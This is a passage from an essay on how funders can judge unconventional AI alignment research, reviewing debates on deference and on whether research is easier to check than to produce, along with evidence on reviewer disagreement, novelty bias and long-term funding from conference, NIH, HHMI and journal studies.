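Modesty has a different weakness, in that someone has to choose which group to defer to. Lewis discusses a person in the early 1940s who wonders whether vastly more powerful bombs are possible. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The person would have needed to know something about the physics to recognise that the physicists were the right people to ask.

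A survey on alignment could ask machine learning professors, who know a great deal about training networks but may have thought very little about systems more capable than their makers. It could instead ask alignment researchers, who have thought about such systems, but many of them joined the field because they already found the arguments persuasive. Lewis notices the same problem with philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God. He accepts that some subjects have no settled body of experts, and says that his own was one of them.

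A large consensus may also contain only a few independent opinions. Lewis complained that the effective altruism community deferred far too much to a handful of thought leaders. Suppose a third person, Charlie, also puts the chance of an oak at 40%. The average of the three first impressions is about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam, and Charlie averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, he gets 60%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends that people report their own impression separately from the belief they hold after hearing everyone else. A grant panel could easily do this by collecting scores before its members talk.

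Yudkowsky defers to particular people when he has seen them do better than he did. He once spent about two months with a colleague, Anna Salamon, writing a lesson for local groups on avoiding the sunk cost fallacy, although she had advised finding volunteers and improvising. The lesson failed when a group leader tried it, and he concluded that her judgement in such disagreements was at least as good as his. He learned this from a quick, obvious failure that did little harm, and such failures are rare in alignment research.

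A funder can pay researchers without first settling the philosophical question, because hits-based giving allows for most grants to fail. Lewis himself compares the better contrarians to venture capitalists, who beat chance but are still wrong most of the time, and he concedes that a community where everyone deferred would discover nothing new. So a modest funder could back Kosoy while believing that she is probably mistaken. Modesty is much less useful for deciding which contrarians to back when hundreds apply.

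### Whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on good work being nearly as hard to recognise as to produce. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating is easier than generating across a wide range of tasks, including alignment research. Comparing two smartphones takes far less skill than building one, and a referee can read a paper in hours even if it took months to write. Leike was mainly thinking of people supervising AI systems that do the research, but the point applies to human applicants too. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made a similar case that year in his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He thought that research is much easier to check than to produce in practically every field, and he expected the same of alignment.

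If judging research takes less insight than producing it, committees could recognise good alignment research even if very few people can produce it. Andrew Wiles worked alone for years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which hardly anyone else could have produced, but refereeing exposed a serious gap in his first version in 1993.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, answered that the general claim gets much of its appeal from a biased set of examples. Computer scientists like to illustrate it with puzzles such as Sudoku, where a solution takes work to find and almost none to check. These puzzles belong to a class of problems called NP, which includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding a solution. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that is sure to stop eventually, but no general procedure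 can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

A reviewer can partly defend herself by refusing to consider any program that isn't written so that she can see why it halts, much as a journal refuses a theorem without a proof. Kosoy can meet that demand by proving her theorems, but she can't show in the same way that their assumptions are relevant, which a funder also has to judge.

Wentworth also gave a more everyday example, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows some of the room's air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it, but buyers rate these machines highly because the air coming out feels cold. Christiano thought Wentworth was exaggerating the defect. Temperature measurements could help settle that disagreement, and Wentworth later tested the machine in his own flat.

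Judging research may also be easier than doing it and still take more time than reviewers have. If a research programme takes five years to develop, judging it might take a tenth of that time, but that is still six months for someone with the right training, and most reviewers have a few hours. The time needed also depends on the verdict. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can often explain it to the others in a few minutes, but establishing that there is no such flaw can take as long as the research did. A panel could therefore be good at catching mistakes but poor at identifying ideas worth years of work.

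Joe Carlsmith's 2025 distinction between empirical and conceptual work explains much of this disagreement. If a researcher claims that her method detects lying in language models, others can train a model to lie and see whether the method detects it. If she claims that no such method will keep working once models become much more capable, nobody can test this yet, and the experts disagree. Yudkowsky and Christiano have both worked on alignment for many years and know each other's arguments well, but they still disagree widely. At least one of them must be badly misjudging some of those arguments, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Many years of study therefore don't guarantee that a person can recognise a good argument on conceptual questions. This is a problem for Leike and Christiano, and also for Yudkowsky, because an outsider has no obvious reason to think he is the exception.

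### Judgement that experts can't put into words

Experts may rely partly on tacit judgement, which they can't fully state in their arguments. For example, an experienced supervisor may sense that a thesis plan won't work well before she can explain what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim when he says that he has an ability he can't teach.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement written criteria miss. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. For academic work, these included conference decisions, prizes and citations. They compared two kinds of model that predict which texts people prefer. One used only criteria that somebody could program or write down, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The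 other also learned directly from the texts and the verdicts. If the second predicts better, it has picked up a preference that reviewers share but the criteria don't capture.

A longer list of criteria might have closed the gap, so the researchers searched for criteria in several rounds and estimated how much the undiscovered ones could add, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the latest round still finds many new criteria, many more probably remain. After this correction, written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in peer review, creative writing and humour. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judging, and human annotators associated it with work that was novel, surprising or clearly written.

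None of this was safety research, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge. They tried to remove irrelevant signals, but a model trained on reviewers' verdicts could still learn the reviewers' shared prejudices along with their insight.

Even so, the result should worry anyone who designs a scoring form. A funder that only adds up marks for clarity, feasibility and track record loses whatever the reviewers noticed but the form didn't ask about, and this loss may be greatest for unusual proposals. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight their models gave to written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference they lost. Human reviewers using a form may or may not behave the same way. An easy precaution is to ask each reviewer for an overall verdict before she fills in the form.

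But a reviewer who doesn't have to give reasons can also hide bad ones, even from herself. The start-up judges who gave higher scores to founders from their own old school may have thought they were following an instinct for talent.

A funder could test for real tacit judgement without waiting to see whether AI turns out well. If some experts have a sense for good conceptual work, they should agree more than other researchers do about proposals they have read separately. Nobody appears to have published such a test for conceptual arguments about AI safety. The judges would have to come from different schools of thought, since agreement among people who all learned the subject from Yudkowsky might show only that he had taught them the same things.

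## Controlled experiments on reviewers

Researchers have tested whether reviewers agree by giving the same machine learning conference papers or medical grant proposals to separate people and comparing their verdicts. Nobody appears to have done this for conceptual safety research. None of the experiments sampled AI safety proposals, though the conference papers may have included a few on safety. Reviewers of a programme like Kosoy's have less to check than most of these reviewers had, so they may well disagree at least as much, but that is a guess.

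### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence were programme chairs of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. A paper was accepted if either committee accepted it, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

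The programme chairs of 2021 repeated the experiment, by which time annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on 882 papers. This time the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. (In 2014 the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, had known.)

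| Experiment | Papers | Split verdicts | Split verdicts if both committees drew lots | Acceptances the other committee would reject | The same, if both drew lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2014 | 166 | 25.9% | 37.5% | 49% | 75% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 50.6% | 77% |

People quote these experiments as showing that either a quarter or half of verdicts would change. Both figures count the papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 2014 there were 43 of these, which is about a quarter of the 166 papers and about half of the 87 acceptances that the committees made between them. Most of their agreement was about rejections, and two committees that each reject three papers in four will agree on many rejections whatever they think of the papers. The quarter is the relevant figure for an author wondering whether another committee would have decided differently, and the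 half is relevant for a reader wondering whether an accepted paper would get in again.

The committees did only modestly better than random selection. The 2014 figure is rough because it is based on so few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would confirm between 38% and 64% of them. The larger experiment had almost the same result, so the conference's growth had not visibly made its decisions less consistent.

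Many of the split papers were close calls. In 2021 area chairs could flag a decision that might easily have gone the other way. If a flagged decision counts as agreeing with the opposite verdict, the split rate falls to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the replies, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. The chair stood by the original decision in another 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

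But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously. In some other cases, one committee found a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other missed. So even judgments of correctness, which should be the easiest to make, depended partly on who read the paper.

The committees were especially inconsistent about the papers they liked best. One picked 29 for a talk or a spotlight and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. Chance alone would have produced about one. Chairs choose these papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, so the choice is only loosely comparable to awarding grants. Still, if a funder can afford only its few favourite proposals, another panel might have chosen quite different ones.

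Authors knew about the duplication, and some replied only to the reviewers who had given the better scores, which may have increased disagreement between the two verdicts. However, the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these all count as agreement. Without them, the split rate would be 26.6%.

More recent evidence is indirect. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed about whether to accept a paper. The estimate was 20–25% between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. It depends on a statistical model that underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper.

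### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence broke each reviewer's score into parts:

score = shared quality + the reviewer's general severity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The model splits each score into what all the reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's severity, which is the same for every paper they read, and a remainder. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave these three parts variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for severity, about half of the remaining variation in scores was therefore opinion that no other reviewer shared. In a simulation with that much private opinion, adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

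These numbers also bear on the choice between one judge and several. A single judge who reads every submission applies the same severity to all of them, so severity can't favour one author over another. But severity made up less than a tenth of the variation here. Private opinions made up almost half, and a single judge's opinions would affect the decision without being averaged with anyone else's.

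The 2021 chairs also asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. Co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time, though they had presumably read the papers with care, so careless reviewers are not to blame for all this.

### Whether better scores meant more citations

Consistent reviewers can still be wrong. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, as Cortes and Lawrence point out. They checked whether the 2014 reviewers had picked the right papers by looking up how often others had cited each paper in the seven years since, and they took the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate.

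Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

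That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also a doubtful measure of value, since a sound paper on an unfashionable question may attract few. Still, the committees chose papers mainly by score, and among accepted papers the scores barely predicted later influence.

The reviewers also had to say whether each paper might have a major impact, and their answers did a little better, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was the reviewer's confidence in her own review, at 0.25, although nobody had intended it as a forecast. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. If so, confidence would be a poor guide to an agenda like Kosoy's, which Habryka backed without fully understanding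 it.

### Agreement about grant proposals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of its research through peer review panels, which judge plans rather than the finished work that conference reviewers see. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated that process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the same application, in either scores or written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

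Reviewers who listed more weaknesses tended to give worse scores. But reviewers differed in how much they thought a weakness should lower the score, according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), an article from the researchers' university. Two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses could therefore give quite different scores.

Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* describes an important limit of the experiment. NIH had funded all of these applications, some immediately and others after revision, so the reviewers failed only to separate good proposals from excellent ones. They might have agreed much more about a group that included bad ones.

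In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample to study how many reviewers a funder would need. They had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Again, NIH had eventually funded all the proposals, but for half of them the reviewers saw an earlier version that NIH had rejected.

Reliability here means the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between proposals, as opposed to differences between reviewers and other accidents. For a proposal's overall impact, three reviewers gave a reliability of about 0.2, and Forscher and colleagues estimate that it would take twelve to reach 0.5. Both figures fit a simple formula for a panel of k reviewers:

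reliability = k / (k + 12)

This formula gives a single reviewer a reliability of about 0.08, and a funder would need 48 reviewers to reach 0.8. Few funders could find 48 qualified people for each proposal even in a large medical field, and certainly none could in agent foundations.

The reviewers agreed somewhat more about the applicant, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that they were counting earlier grants and publications, which different people can do with similar results. The reviewers agreed much less about a proposal's significance, for which a reliability of 0.5 would have taken 17 to 21 reviewers. A panel that wants to look consistent therefore has a reason to rely on track records. That would hurt an independent researcher with a strange idea and few publications, even though a publication count may be a poor guide to the idea's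 merit.

Other funders' reviewers seem to agree more. On a similar scale, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. The wider range of proposals in those samples may be one reason.

There is also no obvious way to choose reviewers who will agree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see how agreement varied with factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects were small. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and that more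 expert pairs agreed no more often. Part of the gap between poorer and top applications is arithmetic, as in the conference experiments, because reviewers who put most applications below the funding line will agree more often about the ones below it.

### When reviewers see one another's scores

Panels usually discuss a proposal before the final score. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported how this affected agreement in the recreated NIH panels, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but between panels it was −0.05, about what chance would produce.

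The 2021 conference shows something similar on a larger scale. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 after weeks of replies and discussion, so the committees had hardly moved closer together. A panel's unanimity after discussion is weak evidence that a second panel would agree.

Reviewers seem to adjust to one another more than they follow one dominant reviewer. Huang describes a study of a language-processing conference in which a reviewer's final score depended largely on her first score and on how far it was from her colleagues' scores. Huang also summarises a large randomised trial that found no evidence that the person who opens a discussion has undue influence over it.

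Low scores from other reviewers may influence a reviewer more than high ones. In a field experiment published in 2022, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues had evaluators score grant proposals and then showed them scores from others, varying whether these were higher or lower than their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower scores than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

If they do, sharing scores would hurt disputed proposals in particular. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 5 and 9. If the sceptic raises their score by half a point and the enthusiast lowers theirs by one and a half, the average falls from 7 to 6.5, while a proposal that both reviewers gave a 7 stays at 7. A funder could check whether this had happened by recording first impressions separately, as Lewis advises. If it had, a champion rule would work better on the first scores than on the revised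 ones.

### Whether nearer experts are kinder

In a field as small as AI safety, the people who understand a proposal best often work on the same problem, and one might expect them to be generous to it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a grant competition on endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short, single-author proposals. A group of 142 medical researchers, some from that specialty and some from others, each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. They didn't know who had written the proposals or what anyone else thought of them.

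The researchers measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications. Closer evaluators gave lower scores, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the farthest. The standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Ranking the proposals by only their closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal about 32 places out of 150.

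Boudreau and colleagues think that near experts score proposals more harshly because they notice more flaws. They looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own interests, such as an especially strong reaction to work very close to their own or to close work that was also novel, and found none. But they had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't show directly that the harsher scores were more accurate.

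This is good evidence against the idea that experts judge their own subject leniently when they don't know the author. AI safety funders often do know the author, and that may matter more. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Danielle Li's study of NIH committees, in which proposals that cited committee members were more likely to win funding. Those committees could see applicants' names and discussed the proposals openly. Li also found that the committees' decisions about these proposals tracked a measure of research quality more closely, so familiarity apparently brought knowledge as well as favouritism.

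The same experiment also found, on weaker evidence, that more novel proposals got lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A linear fit puts the difference between the least and most novel proposals at 2.7 points, but the relationship was not linear. A little novelty raised scores, and most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals.

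Nobody can assign novelty at random and keep everything else about a proposal the same, so Boudreau and colleagues used 689 scores for proposals from within the university and controlled for factors such as topic, length and the author's publication record. Highly novel proposals still received lower scores, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these proposals really are worse on average.

A much larger study seems at first to contradict the finding about nearness. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge research ideas. Language models had written the ideas after seeing the puzzle and background of the scientist's own paper, but not its hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part gave 25,139 sets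 of ratings, covering each idea's novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it.

Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. The scientists rated these ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. When the researchers used the ratings to predict willingness to adopt an idea, its rated probability of being true had more than twice the weight of its rated novelty.

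No money depended on the answers in this rating study. Bao and colleagues measured similarity without assigning it at random, so their design can show that preference was associated with similarity but not that similarity caused it. A scientist who has just published evidence for a hypothesis also has good reason to think that a similar one is true. That reason probably doesn't explain all of the preference, which remained after Bao and colleagues controlled for the scientists' own ratings of each idea's quality. Willingness to pursue an idea oneself also differs from willingness to fund someone else's.

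The two studies can both be right, because they measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau counted evaluators as close to a proposal if they worked on the same subject, while Bao counted scientists as close to an idea if they had given a similar answer to the same question. A specialist could be strict with everyone in her subject and strictest with those who approach it differently. An interpretability researcher might judge the methods of another interpretability proposal harshly and still prefer it to one on agent foundations. Neither study tested whether reviewers combine these tendencies.

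### Why more reviewers don't remove a bias

Most of these experiments measured inconsistency, where different reviewers give the same work different verdicts. Bao and colleagues also found, using data from 46 conferences, that when one reviewer preferred one submission to another, a second reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A bias against novelty is a different problem, in which reviewers as a group score unfamiliar work below its real worth. They can do this even while agreeing with one another perfectly.

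Averaging reduces inconsistency because independent errors tend to cancel out, but an error that everyone makes in the same direction stays in the average however many people contribute. Suppose a funder accepts any proposal that averages more than 6.5 out of 10. Two proposals, one familiar and one unfamiliar, both deserve a 7, but every reviewer marks the unfamiliar one down by 1.5 points. A third proposal is familiar and deserves a 5. If each reviewer's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the chances of funding are as follows.

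| Reviewers | Good, familiar proposal | Good, unfamiliar proposal | Weak, familiar proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 31% | 23% |
| 4 | 69% | 16% | 7% |
| 16 | 84% | 2% | 0.1% |

A larger panel is better at accepting the good familiar proposal and rejecting the weak one. But it is also almost certain to wrongly reject the good unfamiliar one, much as Condorcet's theorem predicts for judges who are wrong more often than right. A single reviewer accepts the unfamiliar proposal fairly often because the reviewer's random error sometimes favors it.

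Cortes and Lawrence similarly suggest tolerating some inconsistency, because if reviewers are going to make mistakes anyway, variation may at least keep them from rejecting the same type of paper every time. In the example above, an author who applied to three separate single-reviewer funders would have a 67% chance of getting the unfamiliar proposal funded, compared with 7% from three panels of sixteen. But the weak proposal would have a 54% chance with the same three reviewers, so a field that relies on separate single-reviewer funders will fund a lot of poor work.

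The example assumes that reviewers are wrong to give very novel proposals lower scores, which Boudreau and colleagues could not establish. If such proposals usually fail and the reviewers know it, the lower scores may be right. To find out, one would have to look at what became of the work as well as the scores.

Boudreau and colleagues say that averaging scores or blinding reviews would not correct a real bias against novel proposals. They suggest coaching evaluators about the funder's goals and their own limits, or showing them a measure of each proposal's novelty. They also mention giving researchers money with fewer conditions, which assumes that researchers judge their own novel projects better than evaluators do.

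A champion rule might help less than its supporters hope. It needs at least one reviewer who is far more enthusiastic than the rest, but Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals than for ordinary ones. Replacing the committee with one person wouldn't obviously help either, because their evaluators all worked alone and gave novel proposals lower scores before any discussion. An individual decision-maker would avoid this only if she judged novelty less harshly than the typical expert does, and the funder would have to know that when choosing her.

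## The records of grant programmes and journals

Experiments can show how reviewers score unusual work, but seldom whether the work deserved its scores. To find that out, researchers have studied the records of real funders and journals, which cover decades and sometimes include what became of the work. Most studies of funders compare funded work with other funded work, because researchers usually don't know what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

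### Funding people for long periods

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but were unanimously against the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant and urged him to drop that project, but he spent nearly all his effort on it. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it could work, and the review of his renewal application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

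Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009, final version 2011) but suspect it may be atypical. Capecchi said his funding would have ended if he had failed, and a scientist who took the same gamble and lost would have had no Nobel Prize to draw attention to it. So they compared two ways of funding American biologists. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, funds a specified project for three to five years, and a researcher whose project fails will struggle to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation, selects individual researchers and lets them change projects freely. It usually appoints them for five years, typically renews the appointment at least once, and gives those it drops two more years of funding.

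Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH funding. They removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who had looked most like future HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed.

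The study's preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones.

The two groups' output looked much the same for about the first four years, so a funder that judged people after three years would have seen no benefit. HHMI's first review was lenient, ending about 15% of appointments. Scientists' recent papers did little to predict who passed that review, but they did predict who passed the second, which ended 28%.

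HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, though, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out. Azoulay and colleagues can't rule this out, although the increase in flops is hard to explain if HHMI merely picked the most talented scientists. HHMI investigators also had more money than scientists on NIH grants, and published no more papers per dollar. The programme combined money, time, freedom and unusually good feedback, and the study can't separate their effects.

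The HHMI study also doesn't compare committees with individuals, because a panel of eminent scientists chose the investigators. The panel looked for people who had already published a major paper without their former supervisor, and it considered only candidates nominated by universities and research institutes. The results are a good argument for leaving researchers alone once somebody has chosen them, but they provide little evidence about how to recognise an unknown person working outside a university.

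### Applicants with risky records

Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan studied how the European Research Council, a large public funder, treats applicants who have taken risks before, using novelty in their earlier publications as a sign of risk-taking. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises the findings. Applicants with risky records were less likely to win grants, even if their papers were highly cited. Early-career researchers who won a grant then became more likely to do risky work than unsuccessful applicants, but there was no sign of this among more senior researchers.

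In a 2023 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Stephan and Franzoni doubt that funders can support high-risk research without thoroughly reforming how reviewers evaluate proposals. They don't think setting aside small exploratory grants is enough. The NIH has such a grant, the R21, but researchers use it to prepare for an R01 application, so they have a strong incentive to publish something quickly.

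The European study measures a proposal's risk by the applicant's old papers, which may be a poor guide to the new work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, point out that researchers often run several projects with different levels of risk, and may not send the riskiest to a funder they expect to dislike it. A panel could then reject a cautious proposal from someone whose earlier work was risky, and the study would count that as a penalty for risk.

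Jian Wang and colleagues (2018) compared projects in Japan that had won competitive grants with projects paid for by block funding, which institutions receive and distribute internally. Ke and colleagues report that the competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, the competitively funded projects were less novel.

One explanation is that panels trust strange ideas only when they come from eminent scientists. Another is that junior scientists expect this, so they send the panel their safer ideas and use block funding to pursue the strange ones. The published results of funded projects can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an independent researcher would be worse off than the low-status scientists in the study, since she has no institution to give her block funding.

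### Investigators who change direction

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 cycles of R01 and similar NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. Investigators can apply for another cycle when one ends, and the study tested whether those who had taken more risk were less likely to get one, after controlling for their background, their institution and the type of grant. Scientific risk has no agreed measure, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each.

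| Sign of risk-taking | Drop in renewal rate | Drop as a share of the safest tenth's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Results were unusually extreme, good or bad | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Papers displaced earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Investigator moved away from her own earlier research | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Topic was far from what others in the field studied | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

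These figures imply that the renewal rate for investigators who changed direction fell from about 45% to between 38% and 39%, a noticeable but not prohibitive penalty. The penalty was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for more novel research.

Novelty by itself, however, was associated with higher renewal rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore insist on distinguishing novelty from risk. A researcher who is the first to combine two reliable techniques has a good chance of success even though the work is novel, while a tenth attempt at a notoriously difficult experiment is risky but no longer new.

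The data include only researchers who had already won a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the true penalty is probably larger, because the riskiest applicants may never have won one. That is plausible, but it assumes that panels also penalise risk in first applications. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay lists whether they do among the questions the NIH could check with its own records. Public records of funded grants also don't distinguish investigators who were refused a renewal from those who never applied for one. Somebody who has moved to a new subject might well let the old grant lapse and apply for a different one.

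Another problem is that the measures use the results of the first cycle to infer how much risk the investigator took. A panel that refuses to renew a grant after a string of failures may be reacting to the failures themselves. If so, it is punishing bad luck as well as bad judgement, and researchers who foresee this will still avoid risky projects.

Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty goes too far, partly because the riskier of the renewed grants went on to receive more citations in patents than the safer ones. If panels demand more of risky work, the risky work that passes should be better. But risky projects also vary more, so a few big successes could raise their average even if panels held every project to the same standard.

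### Novelty at 49 journals

By contrast, journals in one study were more likely to accept manuscripts that were more novel, even among those that reviewers liked equally. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2021) examined submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, including rejected manuscripts. *Study Finds No Publishing Bias Against Novel Research*, a blog post about the final version published in 2022, reports more than 20,500 manuscripts from the two biology journals and nearly 7,000 from the physics journals. The study measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were.

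At the top journal, the reviewers neither favoured nor penalised novelty, but the editors strongly favoured it, even when choosing between manuscripts of similar quality. This is some of the best evidence that an individual with discretion can be more receptive to new ideas than the experts she consults. But when both biology journals considered the same manuscript, their editors responded differently to its novelty, so an author's chances depended partly on which editor handled the paper.

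Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, according to Wadley's summary for the University of Michigan. This casts some doubt on one explanation for funders' caution. *Choose Your Moments* suggests that novel ideas lose out when ratings are averaged because they are less likely to get consistently high ones. At these journals, at least, looking for manuscripts that divided reviewers would not have been a good way to find novel work.

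The result refutes the claim that peer review always punishes novelty, but grant panels could still do so. Most work that reaches *Cell* needed a grant first, so panels had already removed some unusual projects before the journal's editors saw anything. Researchers with the strangest papers may also choose not to submit them there. In addition, the measure scores papers as novel for combining familiar literature in unusual ways. Wadley describes the favoured work as well situated in what already exists, and work that challenges the field's assumptions may not be. A manuscript that mostly cites forum posts, as some agent foundations papers might, would be hard to score on this measure.

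*Bias against Novelty in Science*, by Jian Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, examined published papers and found that novel ones tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. According to Social Science Space, the difference was 18% for highly novel papers. This seems to contradict Teplitskiy, but the study has no record of where researchers first submitted their papers. Those with novel papers may have been rejected more often, or may have expected rejection and submitted to lower-impact journals.

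The timing of review may explain much of the difference between journals and grant panels. Journal reviewers can see that an experiment worked, so most of a novel project's risk has gone by the time they read about it. Novel work fared well at the journals and in NIH renewals, where judges could look at results, but badly in first applications to the European Research Council and in Boudreau's experiment with medical proposals, where they could not. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's argument about judging work before and after it is done. The pattern is loose, because the studies measured novelty differently and covered different sciences. If it holds, it is discouraging for someone with a programme like Kosoy's, which could take many years to produce a result that persuades sceptics.

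### When the decider can see who wrote the paper

Discretion also has dangers. At ICLR, the machine learning conference, area chairs decide on papers with borderline reviewer scores. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 such papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that, at equal reviewer scores, chairs were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a paper if none of its authors worked at a top-25 computer science institution.

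The chairs weren't supposed to know where the authors worked. The gap was 3.4 points for papers already posted as preprints and only 0.2 for the rest. The chairs apparently used the authors' institutions as a clue to quality. AI safety researchers often post their work early, which may put those outside well-known institutions at a slight disadvantage.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the clue had misled the chairs. If chairs had held outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders' rejected papers should have done better later than other rejected papers with the same scores. Rejected ICLR papers remain public, so the researchers could trace about 70% of them and compare their later citations, novelty and eventual place of publication. They found no evidence of a higher standard on any measure. The chairs' assumption may therefore have been accurate on average, but that would not make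 it fair to an outsider whose paper was better than the chairs assumed.

### Directors who could overrule the reviewers

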